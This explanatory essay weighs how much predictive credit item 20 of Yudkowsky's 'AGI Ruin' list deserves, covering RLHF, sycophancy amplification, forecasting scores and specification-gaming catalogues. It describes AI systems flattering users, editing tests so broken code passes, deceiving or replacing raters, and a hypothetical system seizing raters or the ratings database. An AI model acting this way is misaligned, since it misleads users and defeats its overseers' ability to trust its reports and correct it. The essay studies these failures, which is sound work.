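# How much credit MIRI's 2022 claim about exploiting human raters earns as a prediction

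## What did MIRI's 2022 list claim about human feedback?

*AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* is an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in 43 numbered entries, on why artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be likely to kill everyone. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He posted the essay on the discussion forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022, and MIRI's website has a copy with the same text.

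Item 20 on MIRI's list concerns human feedback, meaning the ratings that developers collect from people and use to train AI systems. Yudkowsky says that people make predictable mistakes when they rate things, that a system trained on the ratings picks up those mistakes, and that a powerful enough system aiming at high ratings would be deadly. Chatbots have since flattered their users, misled the people who evaluate them and cheated on tests. Whether that makes item 20 a successful prediction depends partly on what it claims and partly on what other people knew and expected in 2022.

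### The argument of the whole list

"Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Yudkowsky writes that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would probably let people build an aligned superintelligence within six months, so he does not argue that alignment is impossible. He thinks it is hard because engineers normally learn by failing, and a failure with a sufficiently capable AGI leaves nobody alive to learn from it. Developers therefore have to train a system while it is too weak to do much harm, he argues, and then rely on its good behaviour carrying over to situations where it could do a great deal. Holding back only delays the problem, because hardware and know-how spread and somebody else builds the system a few years later. He would settle for an AGI that carries out some enormous useful task with less than even odds of killing more than a billion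 people.

The list has three sections. Section A argues that someone has to solve the problem at a dangerous level of capability, Section B lists technical obstacles, and Section C describes the state of the field, including a claim in item 41 that nobody else had managed to write such a list. Item 20 is in the part of Section B on "outer and inner alignment". Outer alignment concerns whether the training signal rewards the right thing, and inner alignment concerns whether the system ends up pursuing what the signal rewards. MIRI has since published a revised edition, last updated in May 2025, which shortens Section C and makes other edits but keeps item 20 word for word.

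### How developers train on human feedback

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Given part of a web page, it assigns probabilities to what comes next, which is a different skill from answering a question well. To teach it that skill, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train the model to score highly with human raters or with a second model that imitates the raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had described the method in detail three months before the list appeared. It explains how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate before the steps relevant to item 20.

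For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers. In this report, a rater is a person who scores or compares a system's outputs to produce training feedback.

OpenAI then trained a reward model, a separate network that predicts which of two answers the raters would prefer. It gives every answer a number, the reward. The usual formula for turning comparisons into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

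P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Solving the formula for the reward gap gives the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer A to B. If they prefer A in 60% of comparisons, the odds are 60 to 40, and A's reward exceeds B's by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

In the optimization stage that followed, the language model answered about 31,000 new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a training algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage used the reward model's scores instead of human labels.

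Developers also add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard gauge of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and subtract a multiple of it from the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what the penalty does. Without it, the best strategy is to put all probability on the single highest-scoring output, and the model collapses into repeating itself. With it, the best strategy has a simple form:

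new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β is the size of the penalty. The smaller it is, the further a modest difference in reward can move the model from its starting point.

The method worked well by the standards of early 2022. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only what the prompt contains, InstructGPT made things up about half as often (21% against 41%). But Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own raters and researchers, and not to any broader idea of human values. Raters also often disagree with each other. Korbak and colleagues collect figures from three RLHF projects of the time, in which two raters agreed in 68% to 72% of cases, and a rater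 and a researcher in 63% to 77%.

Developers have since changed the training method. The 2026 survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* describes direct preference optimization, which drops the reward model and trains directly on pairs of ranked answers, and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes its own outputs against written principles. Direct preference optimization still learns from the raters' choices, so item 20 applies to it just as much. Constitutional AI needs fewer human labels, and to that extent shifts the question from the raters to the principles and the model that applies them.

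### The text of item 20, and four claims in it

In item 20, Yudkowsky calls human operators "fallible, breakable, and manipulable" and says that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Faithfully learning a function from human feedback therefore means learning "an unfaithful description of human preferences", with errors that are not random. He claims that to "perfectly learn and perfectly maximize the referent of rewards assigned by human operators" kills the operators. His reason is that the theory that best predicts people's answers also predicts their mistakes, so it correctly predicts the higher scores they will give to cases that cause those mistakes.

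It helps to split this into four claims.

1. Raters err systematically.
2. A model that learns their judgments learns the errors.
3. Optimization favours outputs that trigger the errors.
4. Perfect maximization of the learned target is lethal.

Claim 1 is about people, and an everyday example shows what "systematic" means. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about item 20 posted on LessWrong in November 2023, one participant recalls a day at a theme park when queues took up 95% of the time but perhaps 30% of the memory. A score given that evening will be too high because the visitor remembers too little of the queuing. Most visitors will make the same error on most days, so averaging more visitors' scores won't remove it.

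Yudkowsky adds that claim 2 describes a fact about "the territory, not the map", meaning that the problem is in the ratings, not the learner. A less accurate reward model might miss the raters' quirks, but a better one will learn them because they are part of what it has to predict. More data and a larger network therefore help the reward model match the raters, but don't bring it closer to what the raters would want on reflection.

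Claim 3 is the least explicit of the four. Yudkowsky says that the learned concept predicts high scores for error-producing cases, but leaves the reader to infer that a system searching for high scores will find those cases. The inference is easy, and claim 4 makes no sense without it. Still, he does not write that a chatbot trained on ratings will start to flatter people, so crediting him with that forecast requires a further inference.

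### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a user asks a question and reveals a mistaken belief about the answer. The model can give a correct answer, which contradicts the user, or a wrong answer that flatters the user's belief. Before RLHF, it gives the flattering answer 10% of the time. Raters prefer the flattering answer in 60% of comparisons, perhaps because it sounds friendlier or because some of them share the mistake. The reward gap in favour of flattery is therefore ln 1.5. Let the drift penalty, β, be 0.1.

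By the formula above, optimization multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(ln 1.5 / 0.1) = 1.5^10, or about 58. The odds start at 1 to 9 and end at about 6.4 to 1, so the model now flatters about 86% of the time, although the raters' preference for it was fairly mild.

If raters instead favour the correct answer in only 60% of comparisons, optimization divides the odds of flattery by 58, and flattery falls to about 0.2%. The table adds three variations.

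| Raters prefer flattery | Drift penalty β | Flattery before | Flattery after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.1 | 10% | 86% |
| 40% of the time | 0.1 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 50% of the time | 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| 60% of the time | 1 | 10% | 14% |
| 60% of the time | 0.1 | 0.1% | 5% |

Raters can make many errors without doing much damage, as long as they are right more often than wrong on each kind of question. For example, suppose one group of raters gets 40% of all comparisons wrong, spread evenly. A second group gets 1% wrong on most questions, but on the one question in twenty where the user has signalled a false belief, it prefers flattery 60% of the time. The second group's overall error rate is only about 4%, yet a model trained on its ratings flatters most users who hold a false belief, while a model trained on the first group's ratings hardly flatters anyone. This is why Yudkowsky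 insists that the errors are not random.

The last two rows show how much the rise in flattery depends on the penalty and the starting model. With a stiffer penalty, flattery rises by only four points. A starting model that almost never flatters ends up flattering about one time in twenty, which is a large relative increase but a small absolute one. Item 20 mentions neither the strength of the optimization nor the starting model's habits, except in the extreme case of perfect optimization.

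Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this calculation in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Under weak optimization, agreement with users' false beliefs rises when agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. If the reward model can match the raters' choices exactly, this happens if and only if the raters' log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer, averaged over pairs of agreeing and correcting answers, are positive. A simple majority for agreement is not enough, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Under strong optimization, even the average can give the wrong prediction, because a few answers with extreme rewards may determine the outcome.

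They also measured whether real reward models favor agreeing with a user's error or correcting it. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they then sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, a simple form of optimization, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others. So claim 3 looks sound for cases where the learned reward favors an error, since optimization then amplifies it. How often that happens has to be measured, and in this test the reward favored the correction on most prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) starts from the same premise, that a reward model can absorb raters' biases and that optimization can then enlarge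 them.

### Names for this kind of failure

The flattering model in the example shows sycophancy, which means telling users what they believe or want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues use a narrower version that is easier to measure, which is how often a model endorses a false belief that the user has signalled. A wrong answer doesn't count as sycophancy if the model would also have given it to a neutral question.

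Sycophancy can be a form of specification gaming, a failure in which a system satisfies its literal objective without achieving what its designer intended. People do this too. A participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* once decided to maximize the number of pages he read per day and found himself choosing lighter books that were quicker to read.

Reward hacking is specification gaming in which a system gets high reward through a flaw in how people or programs compute or assign the reward. One example is a coding model that edits the tests so that its broken program passes. This report treats raters' weakness for flattery as a flaw in how they assign reward, so a chatbot that has learned to flatter because raters score flattery higher is also reward hacking. However, item 20 is about human raters, and the coding example involves none. Whether such failures should count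 in Yudkowsky's favor is a separate question from whether they resemble what he described.

### Why would maximizing ratings kill anyone?

In the flattery example, if β shrinks towards zero, the model flatters every time, which misinforms the users but does not kill them. Claim 4, that perfect maximization kills, requires a system with many more options than two answers, including acting on the world and on the raters themselves.

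The questioner in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* accepted that a reward model would be wrong in places and that people would lose something there, but he asked why a model that is "a little off", in a predictable direction, would be catastrophic. The other participant answered that a model would be fine if it were only a little off everywhere. Human ratings are wildly off in some situations, he argued, and a strong optimizer steers toward the situations where ratings don't match reality. If a sufficiently capable system has in effect learned to aim at whatever makes certain raters press a thumbs-up button, it could lock the raters into mechanical suits that press it for them. If it has learned to aim at the database where the ratings are stored, it could take over the database and fill it with positive ratings.

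The questioner objected that raters would punish any such behaviour during training. The reply was that a system with a good grasp of its own training would know that seizing simulated people in a test earns a bad score from the real people watching, while seizing the real people earns a good one. This assumes that the system's understanding of its ratings would override what it learned earlier. The objection still has some force, because it seems possible that a system learns "don't hurt people" early in training, long before it understands in detail how its ratings are produced, and keeps that lesson.

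The respondent also conceded that item 20, taken alone, is compatible with RLHF turning out fine. In it, Yudkowsky says what follows if a system optimizes hard for human ratings, but not that training will produce such a system. Elsewhere in the list he doubts that it will. In item 16 he argues that training on an exact objective does not make that objective the system's own goal, and his example is evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who use contraception. Claim 4 is therefore less a forecast than a reply to an optimist who hopes that training will make the system want exactly what the raters reward, which Yudkowsky says would also be fatal.

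No chatbot so far can confirm or refute claim 4, because none of them perfectly maximizes anything. Evidence about flattery bears on claims 1 to 3. An argument from those claims to human extinction also needs premises about the system's capability, freedom of action and eventual goals.

### How item 18 differs

In item 18, which readers easily confuse with item 20, Yudkowsky says that a reward signal is not reliable evidence of whether a system did what its operators wanted, because another way to produce high reward is to "deceive, corrupt, or replace the human operators". Before its action is scored, a system might hide the bad result, bribe the person scoring it, or swap that person for a program that always approves.

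Item 20 applies even if nobody interferes with anything. Honest raters who see the actual output and try their best still mark the wrong answer up, for example because they like confident prose. If a model deletes the log of a failed test before the rater can see it, that problem falls under item 18.

The line between items 18 and 20 is unclear, because item 18 includes fooling the operators and item 20 opens by calling them manipulable. A fluent but false argument could go under either. The questioner in the dialogue describes a cycle in which raters punish the misrepresentations they notice and reward the ones they miss, so training gradually selects for better deception. The respondent agrees that this is a lethal problem but thinks it is not quite the one in item 20. On the four-part reading used here, it comes under claim 3, because the raters' failure to notice is a predictable error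 and optimization favours outputs that exploit it. A stricter reader could assign it to item 18, and would then find fewer later cases that match item 20.

### What item 20 leaves out

Item 20 gives no probability for rater exploitation and no date by which it should appear. It names no AI system, though Yudkowsky mentions GPT-3 elsewhere in the list, and it sets no measurable threshold, such as a rate of flattery above which the claim would count as borne out. A forecaster in June 2022 could have given a 90% probability that, by the end of 2024, a published test would find a leading chatbot agreeing with users' false statements more often after RLHF than before. The lack of such specifics in item 20 is part of why critics call the list too vague to test.

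Items 13 and 14 make the absence of a date matter more. In item 13, Yudkowsky says that many alignment problems of superintelligence will not naturally appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. His example is a system that changes its outward behaviour to look aligned and deceive its programmers. He guesses that if this problem is about average in how early it shows up, around half of the others will appear only after it does. In item 14, he adds that some problems, such as an AGI weighing a real chance to kill its programmers and take over, may first appear only when the danger is already complete.

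Neither entry mentions raters' errors. Yudkowsky arguably meant claims 1 and 2 to hold at every level of capability, since he puts them in the present tense and calls the second a fact about the environment, not the optimizer. But he never says at what level of capability claim 3 starts to hold. A reader in 2022 could have taken it to mean that the next chatbot would exploit its raters' weaknesses, or that only a far more capable system would. If the chatbots of the following years had turned out scrupulously honest, items 13 and 14 would have explained that too.

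## How should a prediction be credited when others shared it?

Even if everyone agreed that later chatbots behaved as item 20 implies, MIRI could deserve a lot of credit or very little, because people credit predictions for different reasons.

Priority is credit for stating an idea first. Relative forecasting skill is credit for giving the outcome a higher probability than other forecasters did. Evidential support is how much the outcome raises the probability of the theory behind the prediction compared with rival theories.

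Imagine an engineer who, in 2010, is the first to write that a certain bridge will crack because its steel is brittle. By 2015 every engineer in the region, including her, puts the chance of a crack within ten years at 90%. Half of them expect the steel to be the cause and half expect heavy lorries to be. The bridge cracks in 2020. She deserves credit for predicting it first, but her 2015 forecast shows no more skill than her colleagues' forecasts, because they all gave the same probability. The crack also doesn't support her theory over its rival, since a crack was equally likely under both.

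Suppose instead that the engineers who blamed lorries had put the chance of a crack at 10%. The crack would then be strong evidence that the steel was brittle. A student who had read the 2010 article and agreed with it would have forecast as well as its author, but could not claim to have said it first. A gambler who gave a crack a 99% chance because of a dream would have outscored all of them, but he had no theory for the crack to support.

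Priority depends on who wrote what, and when. Forecasting skill and evidential support depend on probabilities, so we can calculate how much they shrink when others expected the same thing.

### Comparing forecasters

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened:

score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

The logarithmic score is measured in nats. A forecaster who gave the outcome a 100% probability scores zero, and lower probabilities give negative scores, down to minus infinity for 0%.

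Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a guide for users of a forecasting website, illustrates this with a fair die. A forecaster who knows that a six has a chance of about 17% would average 0.72 by saying so and 0.80 by claiming 5%. With the logarithmic score, the honest answer does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54 for the exaggerated one. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe.

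In an invented example, MIRI says in June 2022 that there is a 95% chance leading chatbots will learn to exploit their raters' errors by the end of 2025. Other alignment researchers say 85%, and outsiders say 40%.

| Forecaster | Probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 95% | −0.05 | −3.00 |
| Alignment researchers | 85% | −0.16 | −1.90 |
| Outsiders | 40% | −0.92 | −0.51 |

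If the prediction comes true, MIRI outscores the alignment researchers by about 0.11 nats and the outsiders by about 0.86. Its advantage over the outsiders is nearly eight times as large, even though its forecast is the same in both comparisons.

If the event doesn't happen, MIRI loses to the alignment researchers by 1.10 nats, about ten times what it stood to gain. Saying 95% instead of 85% therefore gives a better score on average only if the real chance is above about 91%. A single success can't show that it was, because the event would still have been very likely at 85%, and MIRI would then have come out ahead by being overconfident. This is why Metaculus advises users to look at scores over many questions. Ten tests of flattery in similar chatbots would provide less evidence than ten independent questions, because their results would tend to agree. In its tournaments, Metaculus typically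 changes a question's weight if the question is highly correlated with others.

Metaculus also calculates a peer score, which compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question. It is the average difference between the forecaster's logarithmic score and each other forecaster's, multiplied by 100. If each group in the table counts as one forecaster and the event happens, MIRI's peer score is +49, the alignment researchers' is +32 and the outsiders' is −81. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so a forecaster can score above zero only if another scores below it.

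MIRI's peer score depends heavily on who else takes part. It would be +19 against nine alignment researchers and one outsider, but +79 against one alignment researcher and nine outsiders.

Which comparison to use depends on the question. A government official deciding whether to trust MIRI over other alignment researchers should look at MIRI's lead of 0.11 nats over those researchers. An official deciding whether to listen to alignment researchers at all could look at MIRI's lead of 0.86 nats over outsiders, but the other researchers also beat the outsiders by 0.75 nats, so most of that credit belongs to the whole field.

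### Comparing theories

Bayes' rule says how an outcome should change the odds between two theories:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the outcome on theory A / probability of the outcome on theory B)

The fraction in brackets is the Bayes factor. The pessimistic theory here is that training on human feedback leads toward catastrophe as systems become more capable. The optimistic theory is that raters' errors are a nuisance developers can find and correct. An optimist may well expect chatbots to flatter people for a few years. Suppose the outcome has a probability of 95% on the pessimistic theory and 85% on the optimistic one.

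The Bayes factor is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12. Someone who started at even odds should give the pessimistic theory about 53%. Ten independent successes of the same size would raise it only to about 75%. If the outcome were 40% likely under the optimistic theory, a single success would raise the pessimistic theory to about 70%.

The logarithm of the Bayes factor in the first case is 0.11, the same as MIRI's advantage over the alignment researchers, because both calculations compare 95% with 85%. But a forecaster's probability need not come from a rival theory. Outsiders might say 40% because they have never thought about how companies train chatbots. Beating them by 0.86 nats would show that MIRI knew more than they did, but it wouldn't help settle the dispute between pessimists and optimists.

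Philosophers disagree about whether an outcome supports a theory at all if the main rival theory also predicted it. Alan Musgrave argued in 1974 that it doesn't. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, replies with the example of the precession of the equinoxes, a slow drift that follows from both Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity. On Musgrave's view, the drift supported Newton's theory in 1900 but stopped supporting it once Einstein had a rival theory, although neither Newton's theory nor the drift had changed. Worrall thinks it makes more sense to say that the drift supports both theories and so doesn't favor either one over the other.

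Bayes' rule leads to Worrall's conclusion here. Suppose the outcome has a probability of only 10% on a third theory, that raters' errors cancel out and leave chatbots honest. If all three theories start at one third, the outcome raises the pessimistic theory to 50% and the optimistic theory to 45%, and lowers the third to 5%. Both the pessimist and the optimist can then truthfully say that the outcome confirmed their theories.

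### Scoring a claim without a stated probability

Yudkowsky gives no probability in item 20, so anyone scoring it has to supply one. His confident wording might suggest a probability between 80% and 99%. Against outsiders at 40%, that gives him an advantage of between 0.69 and 0.91 nats, so he does better than they do anywhere in that range. Against alignment researchers at 85%, the result runs from −0.06 to +0.15 nats, so he might have done slightly worse than they did.

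If alignment researchers said 85%, even a forecaster who said 100% would beat them by only 0.16 nats, so this limit holds whatever probability Yudkowsky had in mind. The same limit applies to theories. If the rival theory gives an outcome a probability of 85%, a theory that starts at 50% can rise to at most about 54% by predicting it. Finding out what other researchers expected in 2022 is therefore more useful than arguing about whether Yudkowsky meant 90% or 99%.

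The claim's missing date is a bigger problem. Yudkowsky might have been 95% sure that AI systems would exploit raters' errors eventually, but only 60% sure that they would do so by the end of 2025, since he argues in items 13 and 14 that some problems appear only in very capable systems. If the outcome had a 60% chance under the pessimistic theory and an 85% chance under the optimistic one, observing it lowers the probability of the pessimistic theory from 50% to about 41%. The pessimistic theory loses credit because it would also have fitted honest chatbots.

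A forecast without a deadline has no set date on which it fails. By contrast, a Metaculus question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030 resolves to no if nobody new has landed by then.

### Does it matter that the prediction came first?

Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, imagine three scientists. The first makes a prediction, tests it and is right. The second collects evidence and changes her theory to fit it. The third does the same in secret, then publicly "predicts" what she has already seen. Most people would feel that the third is claiming more support for her theory than it has. But if it makes no difference whether a theory came before the evidence, she has lied only about something incidental.

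Philosophers say that a theory accommodates a fact if its author built it to fit that fact. Predictivism is the view that a fact supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory accommodated it. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell argued that a theory that predicted a surprising result could not have done so by chance and so must be true, while John Stuart Mill thought that such successes should impress only the ignorant (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prediction versus Accommodation*, 2018).

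Scientists still disagree about whether correctly predicting new phenomena is better evidence than explaining known ones. Schindler's *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness* surveyed 492 natural and social scientists and 86 philosophers. Among both natural scientists and philosophers, 54.7% said that prediction was better evidence. Only 36.4% of social scientists agreed, while 42.5% said that the two counted equally.

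A thought experiment by Patrick Maher makes a good case for predictivism. Two people each write down the same list of 100 coin tosses. One has watched the first 99 and guesses the last. The other wrote the whole list before the first toss, and the first 99 entries turned out to be right. It seems reasonable to trust the second person much more about the final toss. The chance of getting 99 tosses right by luck is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so that person almost certainly has some method that works.

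Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. Now it hardly matters who saw which tosses, because anyone can see the pattern and continue it. Lange concludes that the order of theory and evidence matters only as a clue to whether something connects the outcomes in the list.

Most predictivists now hold a weak version of the view, in which a successful prediction is a sign of something else good about a theory or its author, such as a reliable method. John Maynard Keynes gave a similar explanation for why prediction seems special. He thought that people who propose a theory before seeing the evidence usually have some other reason for believing it. The extra support for the theory comes from that reason, so a lucky guess gets no extra support from being made before the evidence was seen.

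If Keynes is right, the best way to judge item 20 is by its argument. Readers can check that argument themselves, so they don't need to treat Yudkowsky's success as a sign that he had a hidden method. His success also doesn't tell them much about his methods, because one forecast of an outcome that other informed people may also have thought likely is closer to calling one toss of a weighted coin than 99 tosses of a fair one.

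### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Because measurements contain random errors, a curve wiggly enough to pass through nearly every point on a graph follows the errors as well as the real pattern, so it predicts new points badly.

One safeguard is the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes a model for each number that its author can adjust. In the form that Hitchcock and Sober use, the score is:

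ln P(data, given the model's best-fitting curve) − number of adjustable parameters

Suppose a curve with three adjustable parameters gives the data a log-probability of −20, and one with ten gives −16. The ten-parameter curve fits better, but subtracting one for each parameter gives it a score of −26, compared with −23 for the simpler curve, so the simpler curve should do better on new data.

Somebody who predicts new data successfully has probably not overfitted the old data. But a reader who can see both models and calculate their scores doesn't need that clue. Building a hypothesis to fit the data is also sometimes harmless, as when a woman measures her desk at 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. Douglas and Magnus add that the argument applies mainly to the step from raw data to a pattern, and much less to the step from a pattern to a general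 theory that explains it.

Item 20 contains no equation, so nobody can count its adjustable parameters. Hitchcock and Sober allow that successful prediction can be informative in such cases. The text dates from June 2022, so Yudkowsky can't have fitted it to chatbots that came out later, which helps MIRI. But a reader can still overfit by choosing which part of the list to score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that looked for links between many experiences in infancy, such as weaning and toilet training, and later traits such as nail biting. The study found several high correlations, but with so many pairs, some were likely to appear by chance.

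MIRI's list has 43 entries. If each had an independent 10% chance of looking right by luck, there would be a 99% chance that at least one did. This doesn't show that item 20 was right by luck, since it comes with an argument and some of the other entries are not forecasts. But anyone who picks it out because it looks successful and then treats it as a fair sample of Yudkowsky's forecasting makes the same mistake as a researcher who reports only the high correlations.

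Accommodation may even have an advantage over prediction. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) points out that scientists can't have faked data to fit a theory they hadn't yet thought of. A researcher who came across chatbot flattery while testing something else therefore deserves a little more trust in her data than one who had publicly forecast it and so had a motive to find it.

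### Evidence that people already had

Facts known before June 2022 raise a different difficulty. On the usual Bayesian account, evidence supports a theory if the theory is more probable given the evidence than it was before:

P(theory | evidence) > P(theory)

Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that this fails for evidence that everyone already has. If people are certain of a fact, its probability is 1, and considering it leaves a theory's probability unchanged. No known fact could then support any new theory. Yet long before Einstein, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory did not explain. General relativity explained the shift, and most physicists and philosophers count that as strong support for the theory.

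Colin Howson's answer is to use the probabilities people would have assigned if they hadn't known the fact. Worrall finds the idea appealing but thinks it "extremely tricky" to make sense of, because it is unclear what else a person would believe if she didn't know something she does know. Anyone who now tries to decide what an optimist should have expected of chatbots in 2022 has the same difficulty, because she has to imagine not knowing what happened. If hindsight leads her to say 85% where an optimist at the time would have said 50%, she will give the pessimistic theory too little credit. With 50%, the outcome would have raised the theory's probability from even odds to about 66%.

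Worrall thinks credit depends on whether the theorist needed the fact to construct the theory, and that dates are irrelevant. A fact is use-novel for a theory if the theorist didn't use it to construct the theory. Mercury's orbit is use-novel for general relativity, although it was already known.

A rule that facts used to build a theory can never support it would be too strict. Deborah Mayo gives the example of a teacher who adds up her students' test scores, divides by the number of students and concludes that their average is 1121. She built her claim from the scores, and nothing could support it better. Worrall therefore distinguishes between conditional and unconditional support. Physicists can't derive the wavelength of sodium light from the theory that light is a wave, but they can work it out by passing the light through two slits and measuring the bright and dark bands that appear.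 For somebody who already accepts the wave theory, the measurement settles the wavelength, but it gives a doubter no reason to accept the theory. If physicists then use the same wavelength to predict correctly what happens with a single slit, the doubter has a reason to accept it.

Worrall compares this with creationists who follow the Victorian naturalist Philip Gosse in saying God made the rocks with fossils already in them. Fossils give someone already committed to creationism an excellent reason to hold this version of it, but they give nobody else a reason to be a creationist.

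A theory can also earn unconditional support when a known fact follows from its central idea with few added assumptions. Mars sometimes seems to move backwards across the sky. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add another circle to the planet's path to explain this. On Copernicus's theory, it happens because the Earth regularly overtakes Mars as both orbit the sun. The backward motion therefore supports Copernicus, even though astronomers had known about it for centuries.

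Critics object that outsiders often can't tell which facts a theorist used. Schindler argues that this gives new phenomena an advantage after all, because nobody can build a theory to fit something that hasn't been discovered yet.

Flattery by chatbots follows fairly naturally from Yudkowsky's argument if we add one main assumption, that raters prefer flattery often enough for training to amplify it. On Worrall's account, the flattery therefore gives some support to the general idea that optimization exploits raters' errors. That support doesn't automatically extend to the claim that maximizing human ratings would be fatal, because an optimist can accept the general idea and still believe that developers will correct the errors.

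Researchers had also recorded AI systems gaming their objectives before Yudkowsky wrote the list. If he could have reached his conclusions without those cases, they support his theory even though they came first. If he generalized from them, people who already accept the theory can use them to work out what form it should take, but he needs other cases to persuade anyone else.

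## What had specification-gaming catalogues and reward-model experiments shown?

By June 2022, researchers had been recording AI systems that gamed their objectives for almost forty years. Few had learned from human ratings, and most exploited a scoring formula, a simulator or an automatic test. They are therefore good evidence that optimization finds the flaws in a measure, but weak evidence about flaws in people's judgment. Experiments with language models were more relevant to item 20, but the best known of them measured how far a reward model differs from its raters' judgments, which is not the error Yudkowsky described.

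### The catalogues

In digital evolution, a computer copies programs with random changes, keeps the copies that do best on a score called the fitness function, and repeats. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers in the field for stories of evolution surprising them. They received 90 and published 32. Some describe solutions that were better than anyone had thought possible, or that resembled living things. Others describe specification gaming. One researcher wanted virtual creatures that could jump, and scored them by the height of whichever block had started closest to the ground. The creatures evolved a long vertical pole and flipped over instead of jumping.

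In April 2018, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, merged several existing lists of specification-gaming examples and announced the combined list in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She wanted examples of behaviour that was clearly a hack, not just a poor solution, and let anyone submit them through a form. *Specification gaming*, a review for DeepMind by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), put the total at around 60 examples.

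A public copy of the list has 62 entries. The oldest, from 1983 and 1984, concern a program called Eurisko, which among other things collected points by falsely entering its own name as the creator of valuable items. The most recent is from 2021, so every case in this copy is older than item 20. Fourteen of the entries come from Lehman and colleagues' collection.

Human ratings played a part in about six of the 62 cases. In four of them, an agent playing a video game exploited a reward model learned from human feedback. In Pong, for example, the agent kept the ball bouncing back and forth instead of winning the point. In another case, a bug reversed the sign of the reward for a language model trained on human preferences, and the model learned to write obscenities. The only listed system that fooled its human raters was a robot hand that merely seemed to grasp an object.

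A looser count could include a robot arm that fooled an image classifier trained on pictures of the goal, but no human rated the arm. The catalogues contain more examples of cheating on automatic tests. One program-repair system earned its score when its output matched a file of correct output. The system deleted the file and output nothing, an early example of the kind of cheating recently seen in coding models.

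### The boat and the Lego block

In the computer game Coast Runners, the designers wanted a boat to finish a race as quickly as possible. They also gave it points for hitting green blocks along the track, to help it learn before it had ever reached the finish. The boat learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks over and over.

Suppose each block is worth 10 points, and an agent passes 30 blocks in a full race lasting 100 seconds, or three blocks every 5 seconds by going in a small circle. Finishing the race earns 300 points, while circling earns 600 in the same time and can go on indefinitely. An agent that maximizes points should circle, so the learning algorithm worked properly and the reward was at fault.

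A standard way to avoid this problem is to give each position on the track a value, such as its distance along the course, and reward only the change in value from one moment to the next. A boat that circles back to where it started then earns no net reward, because its gains and losses cancel out. Krakovna and colleagues note that rewards for intermediate steps can change the best strategy if they aren't designed this way.

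In the Lego case, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. Flipping raises the bottom face by the height of the red block, and stacking raises it by the height of the blue block. If the blocks are the same size, both earn the same reward, but flipping is much easier.

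The designer could also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but somebody has to think of these conditions in advance. Krakovna and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to recognize success than to define it, which is an argument for learning the reward from human feedback. A person watching the boat or the arm would have given it a low rating immediately. Krakovna and colleagues add that the reward model may still generalize badly, or the feedback itself may be inaccurate.

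### What a catalogue leaves out

Lehman and colleagues call their catalogue a "greatest hits" collection. They asked for surprises, so researchers had no reason to send them the many experiments in which evolution did roughly what was wanted. Krakovna's list also leaves out experiments that went as intended. Its 62 cases could have come from 100 experiments, a failure rate of 62%, or from 100,000, a rate of 0.06%.

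The length of the list also depends on publicity. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Specification gaming examples in AI* wrote that recent attention had brought in a number of new submissions, so a longer list is not a sign that gaming has become more common.

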